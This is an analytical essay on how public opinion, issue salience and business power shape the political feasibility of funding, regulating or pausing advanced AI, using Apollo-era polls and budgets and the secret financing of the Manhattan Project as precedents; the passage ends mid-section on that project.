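# Public opinion and the political feasibility of government action on advanced AI, with the Apollo programme as precedent

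## What political feasibility means and how opinion is thought to reach policy

Political feasibility is a government's ability to adopt a measure, pay for it and keep it in force, given the country's legislators, voters and organised interests. It differs from technical feasibility (whether the measure would work) and from desirability (whether anyone ought to want it). Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the small number of companies that train them are called frontier developers. Governments can fund the development of these models, do it themselves, regulate it, pause it or conceal it, and each option requires someone's consent.

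Surveys find large majorities in favour of regulating AI, yet governments have often acted late, weakly or in the opposite direction. By contrast, Congress kept funding Apollo, the American Moon programme, while much of the public thought it cost too much. Majority support therefore does not guarantee a policy, and apparently is not always needed to sustain one. Political scientists have several conflicting accounts of how public opinion affects policy.

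### Five kinds of government action

Of the forms of government action, funding needs the least public consent. A legislature that already pays for research can add a budget line for AI safety work or computing hardware, and the United States Congress makes similar additions every year in appropriations bills that few voters read. The funding depends on the consent of the committee members who write those bills, which they must renew the next year.

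A state project, in which the government builds or owns the systems itself, also needs funding first, but the sums are large enough that others competing for the same budget will notice. Besides securing the money, the government must win over the scientists and companies whose staff and machines it needs.

Regulation costs the government little but costs the regulated firms a lot, so it meets organised opposition from the start. A US federal law needs a majority in the House, in practice usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. Major European Union laws normally need approval from both the European Parliament and the member governments. Officials then have to write the detailed rules, and the courts have to uphold them.

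A pause is the most demanding form of regulation. Developers lose revenue for as long as it lasts. Competitors abroad may carry on, so its sponsors need either foreign governments to join in or voters who accept the risk of falling behind. Support must also last beyond the vote, because pressure to lift the pause grows with time.

A secret programme depends on the fewest people: an executive, the handful of legislators who know what the money is for, and staff who keep quiet. It needs the public's consent only once it is disclosed, and pollsters cannot measure that consent beforehand without giving the secret away.

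### Opinion, salience and acquiescence

Opinion is the side people take on a question. Salience is how much the question occupies their attention and affects their votes. A person can hold a firm opinion on a question that has almost no salience for them. Pollsters often measure salience by asking an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country, but an issue can drop out of the answers because conditions have improved, even if people still care about it. Acquiescence is the public's toleration of a policy it does not actively support, and it may be all a government needs to fund a programme.

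A hypothetical district of 100,000 voters shows why the difference between opinion and salience matters. A bill would require AI developers to submit their models for testing; 70,000 voters favour it and 30,000 oppose it. Only 2% of the supporters, or 1,400 people, will choose their candidate on this issue. The opponents include people who work for or invest in the affected firms, and 10% of the opponents, or 3,000 people, will vote on the issue. A legislator who knows that most voters favour the bill therefore still has a reason to vote against it, because backing it would lose her a net 1,600 votes and would shrink her lead by 3,200 if all these voters moved between her and her rival.

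Winning more people over helps surprisingly little. With support at 80% and the same intensities, the sums are 1,600 against 2,000, and support would have to pass 83.3% before the bill gained her anything. Raising salience among the people who already agree is much quicker. The general condition is

$$p \, s > (1-p) \, o$$

where $p$ is the share of voters in favour, $s$ the share of supporters who vote on the issue and $o$ the share of opponents who do. With $p$ at 70% and $o$ at 10%, the break-even value of $s$ is about 4.3%. At 5% the supporters supply 3,500 votes and the bill has become a net gain of 500. At 10% the score is 7,000 to 3,000, and the poll is at last a fair guide to the politics.

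Publicity seldom reaches only one side, though. If news coverage raises the figure for supporters to 5% while an advertising campaign raises the figure for opponents to 15%, the opponents are ahead again, by 4,500 to 3,500. The arithmetic leaves out money, expertise and safe seats, and a real legislator has to guess at the percentages. It also doesn't explain where the 2% comes from or what would change it.

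### The public as thermostat

Most polls about government spending ask for a relative judgment. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, education and so on. The answer depends both on how much people want and on how much they think they are getting. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, turned this into a model:

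$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t$$

Here $R$ is the relative preference, $P^*$ the level of policy that the public would like and $P$ the level in place. If Congress raises defence spending, $R$ falls even though nobody has changed their mind about defence. The room has simply got warmer. To test this, Wlezien worked with yearly changes:

$$\Delta R_t = \beta_1 \Delta P^*_t + \beta_2 \Delta P_t + e_t$$

He expected $\beta_1$ to be positive and $\beta_2$ to be negative. He measured $R$ as the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". He could not observe $P^*$, so for defence he used Americans' net dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in.

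Wlezien found that from 1977 to 1991, each one per cent real rise in defence appropriations went with a 2.7-point fall in net support for more defence spending. The estimate rests on fifteen yearly observations, so its exact size is somewhat uncertain, but the effect stayed strong when he dropped the two years with the biggest increases. For social programmes the corresponding fall was only 0.18 points. Welfare was the only individual social programme for which the effect appeared reliably. It also appeared when he combined the budgets for cities, education, the environment, health and welfare, as if people had heard that Congress was cutting "social programmes" without hearing which ones. The model did less well for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, which Wlezien explains by the public picking up little information about decisions in those areas.

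Wlezien tested whether the public reacts to policy. There is less evidence that policy reacts to the public and so closes the gap between what people want and what government does. He observed that spending preferences drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and a liberal one through the 1980s. If policymakers had followed these preferences closely, the preferences would have settled quickly instead of swinging for a decade at a time, so he concluded that policy only partly reflects what the public wants.

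If public opinion on AI works this way, a majority for "more regulation" partly reflects how little regulation exists. It should shrink after a law that people notice and grow after a repeal, even if nobody's underlying view of AI changes. In a responsive system, governments would legislate until the demand for more died down. But AI regulation looks more like space policy than defence policy, because it has no single budget figure for the news to report and much of it is technical. A government could pass a serious law and see no change in the polls, or weaken one without political consequences.

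In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Mary Layton Atkinson and colleagues apply the thermostatic model only to partisan issues. They propose separate models for nonpartisan issues and for cultural shifts, in which changing values move opinion over the long term. Which model applies to AI therefore depends partly on whether the parties end up taking opposite sides.

### Attention that comes and goes

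In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) wrote that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even if the issue is crucially important and remains unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

In the pre-problem stage, the bad conditions already exist and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Dramatic events then bring on alarmed discovery and a euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem soon. In the third stage, people slowly realise how much a solution would cost and that it would require sacrifices from those who benefit from things as they are. Downs gives the example of cars, which cause smog and congestion but which millions of people are glad to own. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened and some get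 bored. By then, a newer issue has usually entered its own stage of alarmed discovery. The older issue then moves into a post-problem stage, in which it gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

Institutions that a government founds while public interest is high mostly survive after that interest fades. The Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency behind President Johnson's War on Poverty, outlasted public interest in poverty, though with far less money than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively. This may be the most useful part of the theory for judging feasibility, because it separates adopting a measure from keeping it properly funded.

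Downs thought that three traits made a problem prone to the cycle: it hurts a minority much more than it hurts most people, it arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting, or no longer is. AI plainly has the second trait, since many people use the products and investors have a lot at stake. The first fits harms such as fraud or job loss, which fall on a minority at any one time. But the catastrophes that some researchers warn of would fall on everybody, unlike poverty or bad public transport. The third is harder to predict, because AI keeps producing novelties. If AI does follow the cycle, lawmakers will have limited time to act after an alarm, and support will weaken once people connect regulation with more expensive products or slower growth.

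Downs argued from examples and set no length for any stage of the cycle. This makes the cycle hard to refute, because almost any fall in attention fits it after the fact.

### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), asked why an idea that specialists have discussed for years suddenly becomes a serious prospect. He described three streams that run largely independently: problems that officials recognise, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which covers elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. When the streams meet, a policy window opens. Advocates with a proposal ready then try to attach it to a current problem before the window closes.

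Some policy windows open on schedule, with an election or the expiry of a law. Others open because of a focusing event, which is sudden and widely noticed, draws attention to a problem and gives advocates a chance to press for action. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. He argued that a disaster's political effect depends largely on whether an organised group of specialists or campaigners is ready to use it.

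On this view, AI policy should come in bursts, with long periods of inaction and then a law soon after an incident or a change of government. The law's text should resemble a bill that somebody had drafted earlier. Many incidents, even frightening ones, should lead to little if no one has drafted a remedy or if the people in office are hostile to the one that exists. Advocates of any proposal can use an open window, so an incident that helps the case for compulsory testing may equally help the case for a state project or for more secrecy.

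### Quiet politics and the power of firms

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied political issues that receive little public attention. His 2011 study of corporate control in Europe and Japan, *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, traces managers' political influence to sources other than campaign donations. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, quote his central claim that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

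The mechanism starts with expertise, because officials who must write a technical rule need help from people who understand the subject, and the firms do. Politicians have little incentive to learn about a question that will not affect their re-election, so the work goes to committees of experts. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that firms appoint many of these experts or employ them as managers. Journalists also value business people for their knowledge and for a good quotation. Once voters begin to follow the issue, politicians facing an election have to avoid appearing too close to the firms, and the firms become only one of many groups with a say.

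Executive pay in Switzerland, for example, became a noisy political issue, but this took twelve years. The airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, and the public learned how much the managers of failed companies had earned. Campaigners launched a popular initiative in 2006 and gathered the 100,000 signatures it needed. Business opposed it, but voters accepted it in March 2013 with 67.9% in favour.

American evidence supports the same conclusion. An essay in American Affairs reports that Mark Smith studied well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a very large lobbying organisation, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The essay argues that this is because the issues on which American firms can unite are often the ones that voters notice.

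Firms do sometimes win in public, however. Morgan and Ibsen describe a Swiss proposal to raise inheritance tax that was heavily defeated after business leaders warned of lost investment, and a loud campaign by German banks that helped to loosen European capital requirements. The banks had persuaded smaller companies and trade unions that the rules would cut off their credit too. Similar warnings failed in Britain before the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, where opponents called them "Project Fear". So when an issue is salient, firms lose the advantage of working unobserved and have to build a coalition, which they may not manage. Public argument about one subject can also draw attention away from another. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government pursued a loud nationalist politics on culture and immigration while its deals with foreign manufacturers stayed out of public debate.

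AI developers can be expected to have more influence over testing thresholds, technical standards and statutory definitions than over anything that parents or employees talk about at home. Their influence also depends on how united they are. When the British government decided to impose structural reform on the large banks after the financial crisis, the banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for itself. Culpepper suggests that the state may be able to exploit such divisions. He also cautions that raising an issue's salience evens the contest with business only where people get the same news, and that populism has increased scepticism towards the mainstream media.

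### Unequal influence

In Culpepper's account, ordinary voters can win if they pay attention. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were more pessimistic. They compared support for proposed policies among Americans of different incomes, and the positions of interest groups, with what the government then did. They concluded that affluent citizens and organised business had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

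Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, challenged the causal step in Gilens and Page's argument. In their own data, the wealthy and the average citizen mostly want the same things, so ordinary people often get the policies they favour. Calling this a coincidence requires separating the influence of two groups whose preferences move together, which is hard to do reliably with a regression.

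A newer objection concerns the choice of cases. Peter Enns, in an exchange that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog as *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated..."?* (2026), argues that Gilens created a statistical illusion by restricting key analyses to policies on which income groups disagree. A reader's comment on the exchange shows how, with four imaginary policies:

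| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four, adoption becomes more likely as support among the poor rises. Suppose an analyst drops the first and last because the groups agree on them. The remaining two have the same chance of adoption whether 30% or 70% of the poor are in favour, so the analyst would conclude that the poor have no influence, but the same method would show that the rich have none either.

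Enns finds that a proposal is more likely to pass when the affluent like it more than other people do. He interprets this as a difference in the baseline chance of adoption, with policy still responding to everyone, and doubts that it gives the affluent an advantage. Gelman accepts the statistical point but questions how much it changes the conclusion, since it still seems to him that rich people rule. Both agree that the affluent group in the surveys is roughly the top tenth or fifth by income, and that the surveys don't measure the views of the truly rich.

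The claim that average citizens have no influence on policy has therefore lost much of its support. It remains plausible that they have less influence than the affluent, but the difference has been poorly measured. If average citizens had no influence, AI rules that most people want would fail whenever affluent citizens and business opposed them. Either way, the claim is hard to apply to AI, because rich and poor may well agree about regulation, and because the surveys miss the group to which the heads and main investors of frontier developers belong.

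### What would tell the models apart

A law passed after an incident is weak evidence for any one of these models over the others, because most of them allow for it. Cases where the models predict different outcomes are better tests.

If public concern rises and the government does nothing, the thermostat implies that people will keep asking for more regulation, because policy still falls short of what they want. Downs would expect them to lose interest in the subject anyway. Both can happen at once, so support for regulation and attention to the subject must be measured separately. A closed-ended question, with a fixed list of answers, may still show a large majority for stricter rules while mentions of AI disappear from the answers to an open-ended question about the country's problems. After a law passes, the thermostat implies that demand for "more" will fall, but only among people who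 have heard of the law, so a useful survey would also ask whether respondents have heard of it.

A test of Kingdon's and Birkland's theories would compare incidents of similar gravity, some that occurred when a bill had already been drafted and a group organised to support it, and some that occurred without these in place. The date the bill was first written is good evidence of whether it preceded the incident.

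Under both Culpepper's theory and the strong reading of Gilens and Page, firms should win when voters are not paying attention, so such cases cannot distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires a rule that most voters want, that the affluent and the developers oppose, and that has been in the news for months. A win for the majority would favour Culpepper's theory, while repeated defeats would favour the strong reading of Gilens and Page, provided that the firms had not changed the public's mind in the meantime.

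The other revealing period comes a year or two after a statute passes, when officials are writing the detailed rules and reporters have turned to other stories. If quiet politics is the better guide, we would expect developers to use this period to win exemptions, delays and narrow definitions that recover much of what they lost in the public fight. Under the thermostatic model, public opinion would correct this only if people noticed that regulation had weakened.

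## Polls, budgets and votes in the Apollo years

Apollo was the American programme that landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972. President John F. Kennedy proposed it in May 1961, and NASA ran it in public with money that Congress had to approve every year. The programme's record therefore shows how much public support one democratic government needed to pay for a huge technology project over a decade.

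Throughout the 1960s, 45–60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space, according to surveys reviewed in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003). Only one poll, taken at the time of the first landing, found a majority that thought Apollo worth its cost. Many people nevertheless remember the country as united behind the space programme. Launius, a historian at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, argues that the public merely acquiesced in Apollo, while the country's leaders pursued it for Cold War reasons.

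### Putting a price on the Moon

In May 1961 Gallup told 3,449 people that sending a man to the Moon would cost an estimated $40 billion, or about $225 a person, and asked whether they would like to see that amount spent. About one third said yes, according to the National Research Council's *Pathways to Exploration* (2014), a review of the American human spaceflight programme. Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* reports 33% for and 58% against.

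The cost in Gallup's question worked out to $900 for a family of four, and Gallup didn't tell people that the government would spread it over many years. The estimate was also too high, since Apollo eventually cost about $25 billion. The poll may therefore understate how many people would have been willing to pay the actual cost.

In 1967 the pollster Louis Harris asked about the Moon landing with and without mentioning its cost. When the cost wasn't mentioned, 43% were in favour and 46% against. When told it would cost $4 billion a year, only a third thought the programme worth it and 54% did not, according to Roper Center polling archives cited by HuffPost.

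Published accounts of these polls disagree on details that affect the comparison. The main text of the National Research Council review dates the $4 billion question to July 1967 and describes the spending as "for the next 10 years". The review's own appendix dates it to April, and both the appendix and The New Atlantis quote the wording as "for the next few years". Spending over ten years would total $40 billion, the same as Gallup's figure, but over a few years it would total perhaps a third of that. ABC News dates the question without a price to July, so the two surveys may have been three months apart. The priced question also asked about exploring "other planets and outer space", which some supporters of a Moon landing may not have wanted. The ten-point gap is therefore only a rough measure of how naming a cost affects support.

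Later polls show more clearly that support falls when a question mentions the cost. Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?* reports a 2003 survey in which support for a new programme to send astronauts to the Moon was 22 points lower when the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars". In a 2019 CBS poll described in The New Atlantis, 71% favoured sending astronauts back to the Moon, but only 45% thought an extra $1.6 billion for a landing by 2024 was a good use of money. The second question also invited people to think of better uses for the money, so the gap does not measure the effect of the price alone.

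The National Research Council says these swings occur because many people have no settled opinion on a subject that rarely interests them, so they form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, neither the answer people give when a question mentions the cost nor the one they give when it doesn't is the true one. For judging feasibility, the first is the better guide to whether voters would willingly pay, and the second to whether the programme's existence bothers them.

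### Opinion before and after the landing

October 1965 is the only date in Launius's series when more than half of the public favoured a government-funded human trip to the Moon. But when Harris asked that year whether the space money would be better spent on each of several other purposes, 51–58% preferred the alternative every time, according to The New Atlantis. For example, 57% preferred to spend it on removing salt from seawater.

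The first landing, in July 1969, brought the share who thought Apollo worth the expense to 53%. But when Gallup asked within days of the astronauts' return whether the United States should set aside money for a landing on Mars, 39% were in favour and 53% against. By April 1970, 39% told Harris that the Moon landing had been worth it, while 56% said it had not. Harris's question gave the cost as $4 billion a year for nine years, so naming the price may again explain some of the fall from 53%.

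Approval grew later, once the spending was over:

| Year | The effort to land men on the Moon was worth it (CBS) | The space programme's benefits justify its costs (NBC/AP in 1979, then Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 47% | 41% |
| 1994 | 66% | 47% |
| 2009 | 71% | 58% |

The rise was probably less smooth than the CBS figures suggest, because Scientific American's *Exploring Space Can Unite the U.S* cites a 1989 poll in which 77% thought the landing had been worth the cost. Gallup attributes the growth in its own series to older Americans, who came to see more benefit in the space programme. This suggests that the long-term trend wasn't simply the result of younger people, who never had to pay for Apollo, replacing older ones. Apollo's success seems to have changed some people's minds, but a government can't rely much on that effect because it needs the money before its programme can succeed.

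### How far the public acquiesced

Launius also writes that since 1965 about 80% of the public has favoured the status quo in space funding, apart from a dip in the early 1970s. This seems to contradict his finding that 45–60% thought the government was spending too much, and it conflicts with the yearly figures he gives. In the summer of 1965, one third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to increase it, so at most 51% wanted to leave it unchanged. Three and a half years later, 40% wanted a cut and 14% an increase, which leaves at most 46%. Even if we count those who wanted an increase as content with the programme, the totals are only about 67% and 60%.

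The 80% makes more sense as the share of people who were happy for the space programme to exist. Launius similarly said in an interview for Hsu's *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon* that 75–80% of people like NASA and spaceflight if you leave out the numbers. He may have been drawing on similar questions in both places, although he doesn't say so.

*Public Opinion Polls*, an undated memorandum in the Nixon Library, suggests that many people who called the space programme "not worth the money" probably wanted it to continue at a lower cost. The memorandum is not a neutral source, since it also calls approval of 30–35% encouraging, but Gallup's later polls support its claim. From 1984, Gallup offered reducing NASA's budget and ending it as separate answers. Even in September 1993, when the results were the worst in the series, 41% wanted a reduction and only 10% wanted to end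 the spending.

If 80% did accept the programme while 45–60% thought it cost too much, at least 25–40% of the public must have held both views, because the two groups add up to 125–140%. The word "acquiescence" describes these people. Launius says in a later article (abstract in Cowing (2018), *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*) that a small group supported NASA's activities, another small group opposed them, and a larger number accepted the status quo. This is easier to defend than the claim that four in five Americans approved of the level of spending.

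There is good evidence that Kennedy's own motive was the Cold War. In a White House tape recording from 21 November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that reaching the Moon before the Russians had to be the agency's top priority. Kennedy said that otherwise the country should not be spending so much, "because I am not that interested in space".

The public cared much less about the race. The New Atlantis reports that in 1964 only 26% wanted to "go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon, while 66% thought this was not too important. In 1965, 4% put reaching the Moon before Russia among their top three priorities for the government. In 1967, one third thought it was important to get there first.

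But the rivalry probably still made some people more willing to put up with Apollo, even though few of them ranked it as a priority. Harris asked in 1967 whether people would favour continuing the programme at its present rate if the Russians were not in space, and 60% said they would oppose it. The New Atlantis compares this with the 54% who answered the $4 billion question by saying the programme was not worth it, and concludes that competition with Russia made only a slight difference. That comparison probably understates the effect, because only the $4 billion question mentioned a price, which would have pushed opposition up. When Harris asked about the Moon landing without a price, 46% were opposed, 14 points fewer than when it asked people to imagine the Russians were not in space. The questions differ in other ways too, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

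### How Congress came to vote for Apollo

John Logsdon's history *The Decision to Go to the Moon* (1970) describes how a small group of officials reached the decision within weeks. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. A few days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. President Kennedy then asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union.

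A Moon landing suited this purpose because it would require a much larger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets would count for less. NASA had already studied the idea and thought it could succeed without a scientific breakthrough. Johnson also consulted leading senators before Kennedy committed himself publicly. According to Logsdon, the decision was possible because a political need arose when engineers had a plausible project to offer and the president was willing to back it. Launius adds economic prosperity and the public mood to these conditions, and thinks their combination was unique.

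This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window quite well. Gagarin's flight and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion opened the window, and NASA had a proposal ready. The public contributed mainly through its alarm at Soviet successes. It did not have to ask for a Moon landing, and in Gallup's poll that May most people opposed paying for one.

Kennedy asked Congress for an extra $531 million for space in the first year and warned that another $7–9 billion would follow over the next five years. That summer Congress authorised NASA's full request of about $1.8 billion. The House approved the bill by 354 votes to 59, and the Senate passed it on a voice vote, which does not record how individual senators voted. An authorisation permits a programme and caps its funding, but Congress still had to appropriate the money separately each year. By 1964 NASA's annual budget was $5.1 billion.

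Kauffman gives the public a larger role than Launius does. In *Selling Outer Space*, a study of how the Kennedy administration and the media promoted Apollo, he writes that Americans' fascination with a manned Moon mission encouraged Congress to spend enormous sums on it. This can't be ruled out from the polls. Launius's series on whether the government should fund human trips to the Moon has no reading between June 1961 and February 1965, which covers nearly all of the years when the budget grew fastest. People may also have followed the astronauts eagerly without wanting to pay for them, and members of Congress could see parade crowds more easily than survey results. So Kauffman may be right that fascination encouraged spending, even though Launius is right that most people were unwilling to pay.

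### The budget fight of 1963 and the end of the landings

Opposition grew in 1963, when Kennedy asked for about $5.7 billion. Former president Dwight Eisenhower said that anybody who would spend $40 billion on a race to the Moon for national prestige "is nuts", according to the history website Bunk. Philip Abelson, editor of the journal *Science*, argued that the country should spend its research money on problems such as cancer. In Congress, Democrats who wanted more social spending and Republicans who wanted a smaller federal budget both had reasons to object, according to Scientific American.

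Kennedy also had doubts. In September 1963 he told Webb that space had lost much of its glamour, and he worried that the landing would not happen even in a second term. Two days later, at the United Nations, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. The proposal weakened the argument for racing the Soviets, which had persuaded many legislators. In October the House voted 125 to 110 to bar NASA from spending money on a joint landing with a communist country.

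The Senate rejected William Fulbright's proposal to cut NASA's budget by a further 10%, but it accepted a smaller cut of $90 million from William Proxmire. NASA received $5.1 billion, about 11% less than Kennedy had requested. Congress had trimmed the programme while keeping its goal, roughly as a public that accepted Apollo but disliked its price might have wanted. After Kennedy was assassinated that November, Johnson, who had supported the project from the start, kept the deadline of a Moon landing by the end of the decade.

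NASA's budget reached $5.3 billion in 1965, or about $27 for each American. At its height the agency received more than 4% of all federal spending. Accounts date the peak to 1965 or 1966, depending on whether they count the money Congress voted or the money NASA spent. Either way, the budget began to fall about three years before the first Moon landing.

That fall came partly because NASA had finished building much of what it needed, but the agency also failed to win support for large new projects to follow Apollo. In 1967 the country was fighting in Vietnam and had seen riots in its cities, and a fire during a launch-pad test had killed three Apollo astronauts. A chart by Logsdon, reproduced in *The New Demographics of Space* (Michaud, 1986), shows that the group of people who wanted the country to do less in space grew rapidly in 1966 and 1967.

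In late 1968, when Apollo 8 flew around the Moon, the "do more" and "do less" groups drew level at about 30% each, according to Scientific American's *Apollo 8*. Yet NASA's funding kept falling. In 1969, before the first landing, "do more" dropped to about 20% and "do less" rose to around 40%. The enthusiasm was too brief to change the budget. "Do less" also grew while spending was falling, which is the opposite of what the thermostatic model predicts, though Wlezien himself found that the model worked poorly for space.

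NASA's contractors had more at stake than the average taxpayer. They employed about 390,000 people on the agency's work in fiscal 1966 and about 108,000 in June 1971, if we add up Michaud's regional figures. The far western states lost more than 136,000 of these jobs. Michaud says the congressional committees that supported NASA often did so out of concern for their constituencies, but that congressional interest in space also rose and fell with the public's. Local jobs evidently gave some members a reason to defend the programme but did not stop the cuts.

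NASA cancelled the last planned mission, Apollo 20, in January 1970, and two more that September. The September cancellations saved only about $40 million in that year's budget, because the government had already paid for most of the equipment. By then NASA's annual budget had fallen to about $3.3 billion. The last mission to fly, Apollo 17, took place in December 1972. Congress had accepted the goal of a Moon landing for eight years, but once NASA had achieved it, there was no longer a strong political reason to pay for more landings, even cheap ones.

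### Whether NASA's budget followed opinion after Apollo

Alan Steinberg tested whether NASA's funding followed public opinion between 1973 and 2008. He used the General Social Survey's question on space exploration. As he explains in The Space Review's *Having their Moon Pies and eating them, too*, he coded "too little" as 1, "about right" as 2 and "too much" as 3, averaged the answers for each year and turned the average into a score for "tolerance" of spending:

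$$T = 3 - \bar{x}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average answer. In 1973 it was 2.536, which gives a tolerance of 0.464. A tolerance of 1 would mean the people who wanted more spending balanced those who wanted less, and every year in his data fell below that.

Steinberg then correlated tolerance with NASA's budget, measured both in inflation-adjusted dollars and as a share of federal spending. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two moved together perfectly, and –1 that they moved in exactly opposite directions. Because Congress needs time to respond, he repeated the analysis with opinion set against the budget two years later:

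| Measure of NASA's budget | Same year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation-adjusted dollars | .333 | .519 |
| Share of federal spending | –.729 | –.448 |

When the public was more tolerant of space spending, NASA tended to get more dollars but a smaller share of the budget. Steinberg interprets this as Congress catering to both sides, raising NASA's funding in real terms for the programme's supporters and reducing its share of the budget for the majority who wanted less spending.

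This interpretation is hard to accept for the share of the budget. Congress does not set NASA's share directly, and the share falls whenever spending on pensions, health care or defence grows faster than spending on space. Tolerance rose over much of the period while NASA's share drifted down, and two such trends will have a strong negative correlation even if neither affects the other. People may also have become more tolerant because space was taking less of the budget, as the thermostatic model would suggest, and the weaker correlation after two years is consistent with that.

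The result for real dollars is better evidence that Congress responds to opinion, but it is still modest. The squared correlations show that the two measures share about 11% of their variation in the same year and 27% after two years, and long trends could inflate these figures too. The data also begin in 1973, so they don't show how Congress responded to opinion during Apollo, when NASA was a much larger part of the budget and had a race to win.

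Most voters were also poorly informed about what NASA cost. Launius reports that in 1997 the average estimate of its share of the federal budget was 20%, when the true figure was about 1%. By the National Research Council's measure, no more than 9% of adults were both very interested in space exploration and well informed about it at any point over about three decades. This gave legislators considerable freedom to raise or cut NASA's budget.

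### Apollo as a precedent for a state AI project

Apollo shows that a government can start a very expensive technology project when only about a third of the public says it is willing to pay. So a government that wanted to build advanced AI itself might not need majority support in the polls, but it would need a president and congressional leaders with a strong reason of their own, and a public that tolerated the project enough not to punish them for it. A plan that engineers already believed in would help, because the opportunity might last only a few months.

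Competition with China could give leaders such a reason, as competition with the Soviet Union did for Kennedy. But the Apollo polls suggest that voters might not share that urgency, and that surveys on a state AI project will overstate support if they don't mention its cost.

The analogy between Apollo and AI is weakest on the reasons for opposition. People who disliked Apollo mostly thought it cost too much or that the money should go elsewhere, so Congress could partly satisfy them by cutting the budget, as it did in 1963. Many objections to AI are about harms such as lost jobs, fraud or the loss of human control. A 10% budget cut would do little to reassure someone who believes the project is dangerous, and its success might worry them more. Apollo mainly endangered astronauts who had volunteered, whereas an AI accident could hurt people who never agreed to take part.

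This difference matters even if the levels of support are the same. Suppose one third of voters favour a project and two thirds oppose it. Supporters must then be more than twice as likely as opponents to vote on the issue for a legislator to gain votes by backing it. This was plausible in some districts with Apollo, because a contractor's employee could lose a job while a taxpayer stood to save about $27 a year. If only 1% of opponents voted on the issue, just over 2% of supporters had to do so. If fear for their jobs or safety led 10% of opponents to vote on an AI project, more than 20% of supporters would have to do so, which is a very high share for any single issue. Governments will find it much harder to rely on acquiescence when people think they will be harmed personally.

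Private companies also had no Moon programmes of their own in 1961. NASA hired aerospace firms, and they wanted the work. Frontier developers already sell AI systems and might see a state project as a valuable customer or as a competitor that could take their staff and computing hardware. Apollo is an even poorer guide for regulation or a pause, because these would cost the companies money instead of bringing them contracts.

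An AI project would also lack an obvious end point. Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon and return him safely by the end of the decade, and everyone could see whether NASA had done it. That helped protect the main goal while Congress cut NASA's budget. A government that promised to build "advanced AI" would have to keep explaining why the latest system was not yet enough. If it chose a clear target instead, such as matching a rival's system, it could lose its funding soon after reaching it. Losing funding then would be especially dangerous if the remaining work included keeping the system safe.

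## State technology projects that were hidden, opposed or stopped

Apollo was public from the start, and Congress voted on its funding every year. Four other American technology projects were hidden, opposed or stopped. The Army built the atomic bomb without most of Congress knowing what it was paying for. President Nixon moved the sites of a missile defence system after protests in several cities, but the Senate still came close to barring its deployment. Congress stopped a supersonic airliner after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it. It also closed an anti-terrorism data programme, although parts of it reportedly continued in secret. These cases help to show how far secrecy can reduce the consent a project needs, and how a project can lose the public's tolerance.

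### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt that moving from studying a bomb to making one would cost $400 million. Bush warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", according to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011) by the historian Alex Wellerstein. He advised Roosevelt to ask Congress in the spring for the remaining $315 million, as money the president could spend at his own discretion.

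Bush also feared that any committee would dismiss the bomb as science fiction. Wellerstein thinks he was probably right, since the bomb was not a conservative way to fight the war. Secrecy hid the project from Germany, but it also spared the administration from persuading legislators who might reasonably have refused. Roosevelt approved the plan on 28 December 1942. The project cost about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate, and the administration never had to defend the overrun in a public budget debate.

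At first, officials paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had voted under other headings. In *Manhattan district* (1945), a memorandum to the secretary of war, his deputy Robert Patterson wrote that the money came from the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers and a broad War Department heading called "Expediting Production".

By 1944, officials feared that Germany was moving faster, and diverting money no longer met their needs. The journalist Catie Edmondson described their solution in a 2024 Statecraft interview, *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, took Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to see Speaker Sam Rayburn and other House leaders. A few senators had a similar meeting. One of them learned of it by telephone an hour beforehand and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. The officials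 asked the leaders to hide the money and discourage questions about it. Congress then approved $800 million under "expediting production", and Edmondson found no floor debate about that item in either house.

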